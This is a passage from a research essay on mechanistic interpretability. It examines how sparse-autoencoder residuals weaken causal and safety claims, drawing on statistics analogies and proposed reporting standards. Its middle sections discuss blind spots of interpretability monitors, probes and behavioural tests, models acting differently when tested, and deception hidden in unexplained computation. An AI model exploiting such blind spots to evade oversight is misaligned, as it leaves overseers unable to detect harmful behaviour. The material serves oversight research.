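Incorrect features may not account for all of the discrepancy. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the replacement model keeps the original scaling factors fixed, whereas the real model recalculates them after a perturbation. The replacement model also keeps error nodes fixed, although the true residual would change with the model's activations.

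### What interventions can and cannot settle

An intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. In the Dallas example, the Texas features might have been a by-product of reading "Dallas", with no effect on the answer. Swapping in California features ruled this out, because the answer changed to "Sacramento". A small reconstruction residual could not have done so, since the features would reconstruct the activations equally well in either case.

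The tests behind most published graphs are much coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed groups of features and checked the direction of the effect. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a predicted arrow. In their quantitative tests, predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after a perturbation and much less accurate many layers later.

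Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention frozen in these experiments, so they did not test the effects on attention that the graphs leave out. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can be part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answered, a researcher would need to know what kept those features off.

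An explanation may fit the results of many interventions and still be wrong. He and colleagues trained surrogate networks to predict the outcomes of 262,144 interventions on small systems. Although the predictions were almost perfect, 1% of the surrogates were more than 20% wrong about integrated information, a measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole. These errors occurred near points where a tiny change in the mechanism makes the measure jump.

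He and colleagues proved that a finite experiment can reliably establish a claim only if every mechanism that makes the claim false would lead to different results, or at least different probabilities of those results. They audited 223 claims in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and interventions established 220 of them. Many of these are claims that at least one set of no more than k components carries the answer, which leaves open whether other sets also carry it.

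## Could safety-relevant computation hide in the residual?

Most of the claims discussed so far are that certain parts of a model do something, and a reconstruction residual matters little to such claims. But safety researchers often need assurance that nothing in the model is doing harm, and then the residual matters a great deal.

### Contribution, sufficiency and absence

A contribution claim is that a particular part of the model helps produce a behaviour. A sufficiency claim is that the named parts produce it on their own. An absence claim is that no part of the model is doing something harmful, such as working out how to mislead the user.

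The Dallas example supports a contribution claim. The switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" would be good evidence for it even if the residual carried half the signal.

A claim that a circuit is sufficient is more vulnerable to computation hidden in the residual, but researchers can measure how much the circuit relies on the residual by deleting the error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did.

A claim that a model contains no harmful computation is false if any exists anywhere in the model. A researcher who inspects every feature and finds nothing harmful has searched only the part of the model's computation that the dictionary represents. Similarly, a trial of 500 patients can show that a drug works but not that it has no rare side effects.

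### Tracing misaligned answers to features

Work at OpenAI shows how far contribution claims can go without any account of the residual. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, each pair to the same prompt. They then scored every feature in an SAE by its estimated contribution to an answer:

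score = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how fast the loss on the answer rises as the activation changes. A positive score means setting the activation along d to its average value would make the answer less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the tokens, subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

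Many of these features were obviously connected to misalignment, with associated words such as "fraudulent" and "immoral". The researchers then tested the features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. Many of the 100 could make a separate, well-behaved model misaligned or make the misaligned model behave better. Features chosen only because their activity differed between the two models had these effects less often.

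A second experiment used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The top-ranked feature was the same as in the first experiment. It was most active on heated political argument, and the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

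The steering results are good evidence that these features contribute to the behaviour, but the ranking includes only directions in the dictionary. Suppose that a − ā is (1, 1), the gradient is (−2, −3), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) but not (0, 1). The feature (1, 0) scores 2 and ranks first. The missing direction would have scored 3, but a reader couldn't tell from the list that it was missing.

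### Why rare features are likely to be missing

A small residual can have a large effect, as in the example where a 1% error switched on a later unit. A single direction can also control an important behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, and returned to 93% when they suppressed one refusal feature. The dictionary happened to contain that feature, but otherwise the same signal would have been somewhere in the residual.

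Dictionaries are most likely to lack features that are rarely active. In the simple model used earlier, a feature of strength a costs λ whenever it is active and removes a² from the squared residual. If it is active on a fraction p of tokens, learning it improves the training objective by

p(a² − λ).

With λ = 1, a feature with a² = 2 that is active on 1% of tokens is worth 0.01, and one with a² = 100 that is active on one token in a million is worth about 0.0001. If the dictionary has room for only one, training favours the common feature, although the rare one is far stronger when active.

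The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would not reveal that the rare feature is missing. If the activations have a total variance of 1,000, leaving the feature out raises the FVU by only 0.0000001. But on the few tokens where the feature is active, the residual contains a signal about a tenth as large as the activation's typical variance. The feature would appear about 500 times in 500 million tokens, a common amount of training data for research SAEs.

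Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show the same bias. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs. When some features were more frequent than others, three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In another test, with equally frequent features, one design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how many features are missing.

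These results do not show that harmful features in particular are missing. People write a great deal about crime, lying and power, so a dictionary has many examples from which to learn those concepts. Shi and colleagues note that the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet included features that researchers described as responding to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. But a feature that is active on text about deception may not be active when the model itself is deceiving someone, a situation that could be much rarer in the dictionary's training data.

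### The graph of a disguised request

Residuals also tend to grow on text unlike the dictionary's training data. Harmful requests are often unusual, sometimes because the user has disguised them.

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for a disguised request to write malware, which the model refused. Features related to refusal were active on the tokens that introduce the model's reply, but nearly every node on the disguised words was an error node. The researchers could see that the model was preparing to refuse, but could not trace the cause.

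The contribution claim still holds here, since the refusal features are visible and researchers could test them. But the graph leaves out the origin of the refusal. The model worked out what the disguised words meant, or at least that something was wrong with them, somewhere in the unlabelled part. That computation was relevant to safety, and the dictionary captured almost none of it.

The computation led to a refusal, though, so it was not harmful. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised by the errors, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. They also identified mechanisms on many other prompts despite the error nodes. But published examples are selected, and according to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers judged that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

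### What a reconstruction loses

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2024 that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted matched a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. Loss changes slowly with compute, so this does not mean that nine tenths of the model is missing. If the part of the loss that further training could remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a tenfold cut in compute raises that part by about 12%. A seemingly small increase in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in capability. The estimate averages over ordinary text, so it does not show which abilities suffered. A model with an SAE inserted may also fail on different inputs from a smaller model with the same loss.

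GPT-4 is now several generations old, and interpretability methods have since changed. Later studies mostly use other measures, such as the replacement scores of attribution graphs, which researchers cannot convert into an amount of compute. The 2024 figure is best read as an early warning that even a very large dictionary can omit much of what a model uses.

A later experiment tested directly whether reconstructions lose safety-relevant information. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe classifies an activation using a weighted sum of its entries. The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises that were absent from the training prompts. Some test prompts contained harmful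 text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ordinary probes on the full activation scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts.

Probes that used SAE features did worse. A probe using a single feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same type, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

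The researchers also trained probes on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a probe on x.

| SAE | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the original SAE's drop of 0.048 is measured in AUROC, the probe on the reconstruction scored about 0.95. That probe would rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one about one time in 20, compared with less than one in 1,000 for the probe on x. Smith and colleagues concluded that the reconstruction discards relevant information.

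That explanation is probably right, but another is possible. Both probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, so the training data did little to determine which of several good directions each probe learned. The probe on x̂ may have learned one that happened to generalise less well. Most of the information about harmful intent also survived in the reconstruction. The result is therefore evidence that a residual can contain part of a safety-relevant signal, but it doesn't show that this residual contained the main part.

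### Can probes cover the residual?

Anyone worried about the residual can avoid the dictionary and probe the activation. A linear probe with weights w computes

w · x = w · x̂ + w · ε,

so it automatically reads the residual along with the reconstruction. A researcher could also train a probe on ε alone.

This reply is strong when the harm is known in advance. Ordinary probes take little compute and usually do at least as well as probes built on SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan) found that SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues cite similar results from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on detecting deceptive behaviour.

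But a probe needs labelled examples, and researchers can't label examples of a harm they haven't thought of. Examples of staged deception may also differ from the deception they want to catch. SAEs don't need labels, so they can reveal something unexpected, but only if it is in the dictionary. Both methods could therefore miss an unexpected harm in the residual.

A probe also shows only that information is present, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. A probe that finds nothing may have missed a signal that is nonlinear or that the training examples did not bring out.

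Relying on the dictionary alone can fail even when the residual is zero. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter. This effect, called absorption, can leave the reconstruction unchanged. If the general feature had tracked deceptive intent, a monitor using only that feature would have missed some cases.

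### Can ablation find it?

A signal can affect a model's output only if later layers read it. If harmful computation depends on the residual, deleting the residual should change the harmful behaviour. Researchers can run this experiment on any prompt.

Choosing prompts that activate a hidden mechanism is difficult. Suppose the mechanism is active on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it never appears in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). To reduce that chance to 5%, n must be about 3/p. A mechanism active on one input in 1,000 requires about 3,000 tests, and one active on one in a million requires about three million. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by choosing suspicious prompts, but only if they guess correctly what activates the mechanism.

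Even when ablating the residual has an effect, the cause may be harmless. Later layers may fail because ablation gives them unusual activations, which could explain part of the damage in the subject–verb agreement circuit. If deleting the residual disrupts ordinary language on almost every prompt, the additional effect of removing a harmful component will be hard to notice.

Ablating the residual is more informative when it leaves a harmful behaviour unchanged. The residual is then not necessary for that behaviour on the prompts tested, so researchers can concentrate on the features. This result does not show that the residual contains nothing harmful.

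### How much does mundane content reassure?

Most of what researchers have recovered from residuals is ordinary, such as the phrase "make sure" and the whitespace patterns in Dorrell's tests on computer code.

Some of the residual may contain no features. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations have an unstructured component, and Shi and colleagues describe a comparison that supports this. On GPT-2 small's activations, the reducible part of an SAE's error was roughly proportional to the dictionary's size raised to the power −0.26. On random data with the same number of dimensions, the exponent was about −0.04. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 16% of the reducible error for real activations but only 3% for random data. If activations include a component like the random data, larger dictionaries will reduce that part of the error very slowly, and a large residual need not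 contain many undiscovered concepts.

All this makes it less likely that any given piece of the residual is harmful, but it gives much less support to an absence claim. Suppose researchers recover 1,000 random features from a residual and find all of them mundane. By the same calculation as before, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such features are harmful. If a million features are missing, that still allows for about 3,000 harmful ones. The recovered features are also probably not a random sample, since a larger dictionary learns the more frequent ones first.

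How worrying this is depends on prior expectations. Someone with independent reasons to think a model has no harmful goals will reasonably treat the residual as typical, while someone who suspects a rare harmful mechanism will not change their mind much, because they never expected it to make up a noticeable share of the residual.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests don't need a dictionary because they examine a model's output, which depends on its whole computation, including the residual. A bad dictionary therefore doesn't stop a reader from seeing a harmful answer. For many everyday risks, these tests are the most direct check available.

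However, such tests have the same difficulty with rare inputs as ablation, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. That is why researchers want to look inside models. A more general worry is that a capable model might learn to represent its reasoning in ways that current interpretability tools do not capture.

Behavioural tests and probes are more useful together than separately, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same cases. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful cases. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1% of harmful cases. If their failures overlap completely, both miss 10%. Some overlap is likely, because both methods depend on the prompts that researchers thought to try. In a path model, an omitted common cause like this produces correlated disturbances.

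### Has anyone found harmful computation in a residual?

A limited literature search found no documented case in which harmful computation arose on its own and researchers traced it mainly to a reconstruction residual.

In the nearest case, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) suppressed features associated with a behaviour, then induced the behaviour again while those features stayed close to their suppressed values. Their paper, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, traces the restored harmful behaviour mainly to the SAE residual. The result shows that controlling selected features does not guarantee control over a behaviour, but not that a model would use the same route without the researchers' intervention.

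The lack of a natural case is only slightly reassuring. Studies of harmful behaviour usually begin with features, because features have labels. The OpenAI ranking, for example, could not have included a misaligned direction outside the dictionary in its top 100. A study might therefore correctly identify some parts of a harmful mechanism and miss another part in the residual.

The disguised-request graph and the probes for harmful intent bear more directly on safety, because in both, the dictionary seems to have missed information that the model had about a danger in the prompt. They show that safety-relevant information can be in the residual, but neither is an example of a model hiding a harmful plan.

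### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Some people hope that interpretability can detect deception that behavioural tests would miss. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but falsifying its internal computation as well seems harder. On this view, researchers may not need to explain everything a model computes, because a complex ability such as deception probably depends on organised mechanisms that leave recognisable traces.

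Sceptics reply that interpretability has its own blind spots, including the residual. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, one participant argued that an explanation of 90% of a model's performance might cover only abilities that pose no danger. Much of a language model's advantage over a trivial predictor comes from simple patterns such as grammar and common phrases, which much weaker models also learn.

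An invented example shows why the percentages can mislead. Suppose a trivial predictor has a loss of 7.0, a weak model 2.1 and a strong model 2.0. An explanation of the strong model that reaches a loss of 2.1 has recovered

(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%

of its advantage over the trivial predictor. Yet it predicts no better than the weak model. It might have left out everything that makes the strong model more capable, including whatever makes it more dangerous. The participant estimated, tentatively, that an explanation covering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5.

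Another participant found this compelling but doubted that explanations always need such high scores. The important differences between two models may lie in a few crucial places where one succeeds and the other fails, and researchers could study those directly. Clumsy ablations might also disturb the model and cause some of the missing performance, making the explanation look worse than it is. These are fair objections to using one average score as a pass mark, and they help researchers who know where to look. They don't help researchers show that no safety-relevant computation is hidden in the residual.

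The same participant conceded that point, saying that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would need a "99.9% style bar". That number is a judgement, not something anyone in the dialogue derived. Even 100% would not be enough if it measured only reconstruction, since Olah's toy transcoder shows that an explanation can reproduce its training data well with the wrong mechanism.

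Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues had by then made SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the probe results. They still pursued interpretability, with SAEs as one tool among several, and thought that ordinary probes could already monitor deployed models using little compute.

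The two sides disagree more about whether interpretability can rule out deception than about whether it can detect it. If a feature were active when a model lies, and suppressing it stopped the lie, that would be valuable evidence whatever the residual contained. Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive, because the model might have one that the dictionary misses.

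He and colleagues prove that an experiment can show that a model has no harmful mechanism only if every possible harmful mechanism would affect the experiment's results. Inspecting a dictionary's features does not meet that condition, because a harmful mechanism confined to the residual could leave every feature looking the same. Probes, ablations and behavioural tests each exclude some of the remaining possibilities. They can provide evidence against deception, but no combination of them has yet come close to ruling out deception by a rare mechanism of unknown form.

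## What should a mechanistic claim report about its residual?

Interpretability has no equivalent of the reporting standards for structural equation models. Several groups have recently proposed parts of such a standard, but none of the proposals centres on the residual.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often mistake validation for identification. Validation measures the effect of an intervention, such as how much an answer changed. Identification means stating the assumptions under which that effect supports the proposed mechanism rather than another.

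Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. If the second run's answer changes, the copied activation can affect it. To conclude that the model normally uses the activation in this way, a researcher must also assume that patching did not activate a pathway that is usually dormant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this assumption can fail.

One assumption Lin and Liu list for SAE-based claims is that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. If it does, deleting the reconstruction residual should not disturb the mechanism, but deleting it did disturb the subject–verb agreement circuit.

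Their proposed norm asks authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse how a violation would change the result, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

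Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show the need for this. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separately stating any assumptions. Only two clearly separated validation from identification, and both were critiques of existing methods.

A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, which cannot show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also often disagreed. Their kappa for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

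The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, but only one person coded the papers, and the sample was hand-picked. Neither audit can show how common the omission is across the field. The case for the norm is mainly logical, because readers cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether circuits stay the same when the data change slightly. For each combination of three standard tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B), they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, then searched for the circuit again on each one.

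The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections.

Changing the method had a larger effect. In one Llama test, two variants of the same search produced circuits that barely overlapped (Jaccard index 0.09). Their outputs disagreed with the full model's about equally often (20% and 19% of the time), so a faithfulness test would have given no reason to prefer either circuit.

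Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its mean. The faster approximations that most researchers use added more noise. The instability is consistent with several circuits explaining the behavior equally well, but Méloux and colleagues note that it does not prove this, because more data or better approximations might reduce the instability.

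In a later study, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how such differences affect the conclusions by running 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

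Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, two chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in circuit size. It fell to 27% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement. At equal size, the circuits were also more consistent than random ones. The study covers one small model and one task, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

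### Certified intervention tests

Researchers often run some tests, check the average and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because each extra look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a margin after n tests of

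√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

The total permitted error rate is δ, and the δₙ divide it among all possible stopping points. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same type of interval checked only once. A more complex version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, reduced the margin to about 0.005 in tests on GPT-2 small.

These tests used the same sentence-completion task. Restoring three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) recovered 96.4% of the model's normal preference for the right name, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. About 100 tests were enough to show that each circuit recovered at least 90%.

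Asiaee also requires researchers to declare which inputs and interventions a score covers, and that choice can matter more than the margin. One experiment compressed a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. The compressed and original networks agreed on 99% of tests that swapped about a tenth of those units, but on only 69% of tests that swapped half.

The method limits each score to the range 0 to 1. This prevents a few extreme scores from dominating, as they did in the agreement circuit, but it also counts a large overshoot as a perfect recovery. Asiaee also acknowledges that certification solves estimation, not identification. It can show that restoring some heads recovers 97% of a preference, but not that the model normally relies on those heads.

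### An R² for circuits

Twelve statisticians reviewing open problems in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) suggest measuring how much variance a circuit explains, as R² does in regression. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether an explanation is complete or minimal. They also call for corrections for multiple testing, since screening thousands of neurons will turn up some apparent effects by chance.

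They don't give a formula for the new measure. One possibility is to compare the circuit's output with the full model's on each prompt:

R² = 1 − Σ(full − circuit)² / Σ(full − average full)².

Suppose the full model scores 2, 4 and 6 on three prompts, the circuit scores 4 on all of them, and the empty circuit scores 0. The circuit's faithfulness score is 4/4 = 1, because it compares averages. Its R² is 0, because the circuit explains none of the differences between prompts.

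This would be a useful addition to the faithfulness score, but it would not test mechanistic faithfulness.

### How strong would an omitted cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted cause would have to be to change a study's conclusion. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) takes the bias formula for an omitted variable, the γρ of the earlier example, and rewrites it in terms of two shares, the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the omitted cause explains and the share it explains in the named cause. The remaining variance is what is left after accounting for the variables already in the model.

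The robustness value (RV) is the size at which two equal shares would reduce the estimated effect to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t|/√df.

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, so readers can calculate RV from an ordinary results table.

Their example is a survey from Darfur in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. With t = 4.18 and df = 783, f is 0.149 and RV is 13.9%. An omitted cause that explained less than 13.9% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes could not account for the whole effect. One that explained 7.6% of that variance in both could make the effect statistically insignificant.

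Researchers then have to judge whether such a cause is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett compare it with gender, arguably the main thing attackers could see about their victims. An omitted cause as strong as gender would explain about 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, and would leave 77% of the estimated effect. This comparison helps only if gender was one of the strongest influences. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such background knowledge as an open problem.

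RV measures how robust an effect is to being eliminated entirely, but a smaller bias may still matter. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.48 instead of 0.3, RV is about 42%. The omitted variable explains 81% of the variance in x but only 1% of the remaining variance in y. It accounts for more than a third of the slope without eliminating it.

Sensitivity measures also use different units. For one medical estimate, *confoundvis* (2026) reports an RV of 0.062 and an E-value of 1.70. The two numbers are not comparable, because the E-value is the risk ratio that an omitted cause would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away the estimate.

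### When the residual can be measured

When an interpretability researcher sets a feature's strength directly, the feature no longer varies with the things it is usually associated with. The residual therefore cannot bias the measured effect the way family background biases estimates of the effect of schooling.

The same bias formula can still apply if directions overlap. Suppose a researcher adds a feature's direction v, of length 1, to an activation. Later layers respond to the intended concept with strength β and to an unnamed direction u with strength γ. If v and u have a cosine similarity of ρ, the intervention also moves the activation by ρ along u, so the output changes by β + γρ. With β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the researcher would again measure an effect of 0.48. Researchers can look for such overlaps by training a second dictionary on the residuals and comparing its features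 with v.

For a claim about how much the features contribute, the closest equivalent of a robustness value is a comparison between the residual's estimated contribution to the output and the largest contribution that a residual of the same length could make. If ε is the residual and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, the estimated contribution is g · ε and the largest possible contribution is ‖g‖‖ε‖.

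Suppose those lengths are 0.5 and 4, so the worst case is 2.0, while the actual g · ε is 0.3. If the features contribute 1.5, the claim that they contribute more than the residual is true, although it would be false in the worst case. The gradient gives only a linear approximation, so the researcher should confirm the result by ablation.

The worst case is still informative about untested prompts, where a residual of the same length might point in a more damaging direction. A researcher can measure the residual on any prompt they test, but has to make assumptions about the rest.

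### A specimen disclosure

The example below combines these proposals with the practice of path analysts. It is not an existing standard, and its circuit and all its numbers are invented. In it, a 12-layer model with a skip transcoder for each MLP completes prompts such as "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the". The score is the log probability of the correct currency minus that of another country's currency.

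| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Contribution. Country features in layers 5 to 7 carry part of the influence of the capital's name on the answer. The authors do not claim that these features are sufficient or that no other route exists. |
| Inputs and interventions | 400 prompts about 80 countries, none of them used to find the circuit. Each test gives the country features the strengths they have on a prompt about another country. |
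| Main result | The score falls from 4.0 to 1.6, a drop of 2.4 (95% interval 2.2 to 2.6). |
| Size of the residual | The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averages 0.17 and has a median of 0.12. It exceeds 0.5 on 36 prompts, mostly about little-known capitals, where the drop in score is only 0.9. Values for every prompt are public. |
| Ablating the residual | Replacing the residuals in all layers with their averages lowers the score from 4.0 to 2.9. Swapping the country features then lowers it by a further 2.1. |
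| Swapping the residual | Giving only the residuals their values from the other country's prompt lowers the score by 0.7. |
| Correlation with the explained part | Across prompts, the contributions of the residuals and the features to the score correlate at 0.35. |
| Correlation across layers | The contributions of residuals in different layers correlate at 0.2 on average. |
| Bypasses | Bypasses carry 23% of the influence on the score: 17 points from named features and 6 from error nodes. Another 19% comes from error nodes by other routes. |
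| Stability | Across 100 resampled datasets, circuits have an average Jaccard index of 0.68. The country features appear in 97 of them. |
| Search history | The authors tried 14 settings and chose one before running the 400 test prompts. |
| What would overturn the claim | The swap might also change an unnamed signal that overlaps with the country features, such as geographical region. The claim fails if the drop disappears when the two countries are in the same region. |

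A mechanistic claim needs to report the size of its residual for each prompt, because different sets of residuals can have the same average. An average of 0.17 could come from a residual of 0.17 on every prompt, or from 0.12 on nine tenths of them and 0.62 on the rest. In the specimen, the evidence for the claim is weakest on the prompts with the largest residuals.

In the ablation entry, the score falls to 2.9 without the residuals, so the model's performance depends partly on them. But the effect of the country features barely depends on them, since it changes only from 2.4 to 2.1.

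Correlations between residuals at different layers show whether the errors accumulate. If the contributions of 12 residuals have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.2, the variance of their total is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A table of separate errors for each layer would not show this.

The same numbers would not support a claim that the country features are sufficient. Changing the whole prompt to the other country would move the score from 4.0 to about −4.0, a change of about 8. Swapping the country features produces only 30% of that change, and swapping the residuals produces 9%. The residuals therefore contain information about the country, and we can't tell from the disclosure what else they contain.

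### Scores can become targets

Any number in such a disclosure could become a pass mark, as fit indices did in structural equation modelling. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. The specimen would fail that test, although the features it names appear in almost every circuit. Mahale cites a finding by Hsia and colleagues that two common scores for explanations can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or the explanations themselves.

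Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for the robustness value, because the same value may be reassuring in one study and worrying in another. They also warn that authors can make a result look robust by comparing omitted causes with a weak variable. An interpretability researcher could similarly choose an ablation baseline that makes a mechanistic claim look stronger than it is.

Regulators may still need a rule for accepting or rejecting evidence. Mahale proposes accepting a circuit-based statement only if enough of the defensible analyses lead to it, and the loosest threshold is 80%. In the GPT-2 study, 41% of the analyses led to the most common statement. But vaguer statements can score higher under this rule. For statements addressed to people affected by a decision, reducing the number of possible statements from four to two raised the leading one's share from 49% to 73%.

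Publishing the results for every prompt is a better safeguard than a pass mark, because it lets other researchers calculate scores the authors did not choose. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want reporting guidelines to be one consideration among many, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

### Are the variables subjective?

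A more basic objection is that causal analysis begins only after someone has chosen the variables. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán points out that "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until researchers specify how they would change people's weight. "Truthfulness" in a language model is at least as vague, and describing it with exact activation values does not make the concept more precise.

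The residual depends on the choice of dictionary too, and no list of disclosures can remove that dependence.

Researchers can, however, make the choice easier to challenge by publishing the definition of each label, the passages they used to check it and the cases on which people disagreed, and by repeating the main test with a second dictionary. Freedman made a similar case for fieldwork over statistical technique. His model was John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. The equivalent in interpretability is reading many examples of what a feature responds to, as well as cases where it should be active and isn't.

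### Is the cost justified for exploratory work?

Some of these disclosures require little extra computation. A researcher who has already built a circuit can usually report the residual on each prompt, and ablating the residual takes only a few more runs. Asiaee's tests needed about 100 samples to certify 90% recovery. Repeating an entire circuit search 100 times takes much more computation, and Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects only for GPT-2 small because of the computation required.

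Lan and colleagues think it was good for a young field to start without fixed rules, and they want guidelines that set only minimal requirements. As a precedent, they cite the reporting standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claim. That is reasonable as long as a paper doesn't describe a result as exploratory in one section and as the model's mechanism in another.

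How much a claim should disclose about its residual depends on how people will use the claim. An exploratory post could report only the residual's size and whether anyone has ablated it. A company that cites a circuit as evidence that a model is safe should provide full disclosure. Journals should not reject exploratory work merely because its residual is large. Cinelli and Hazlett make the same point about sensitivity analysis, which lets researchers publish imperfect studies of important questions while showing how easily an omitted cause could change the answer.
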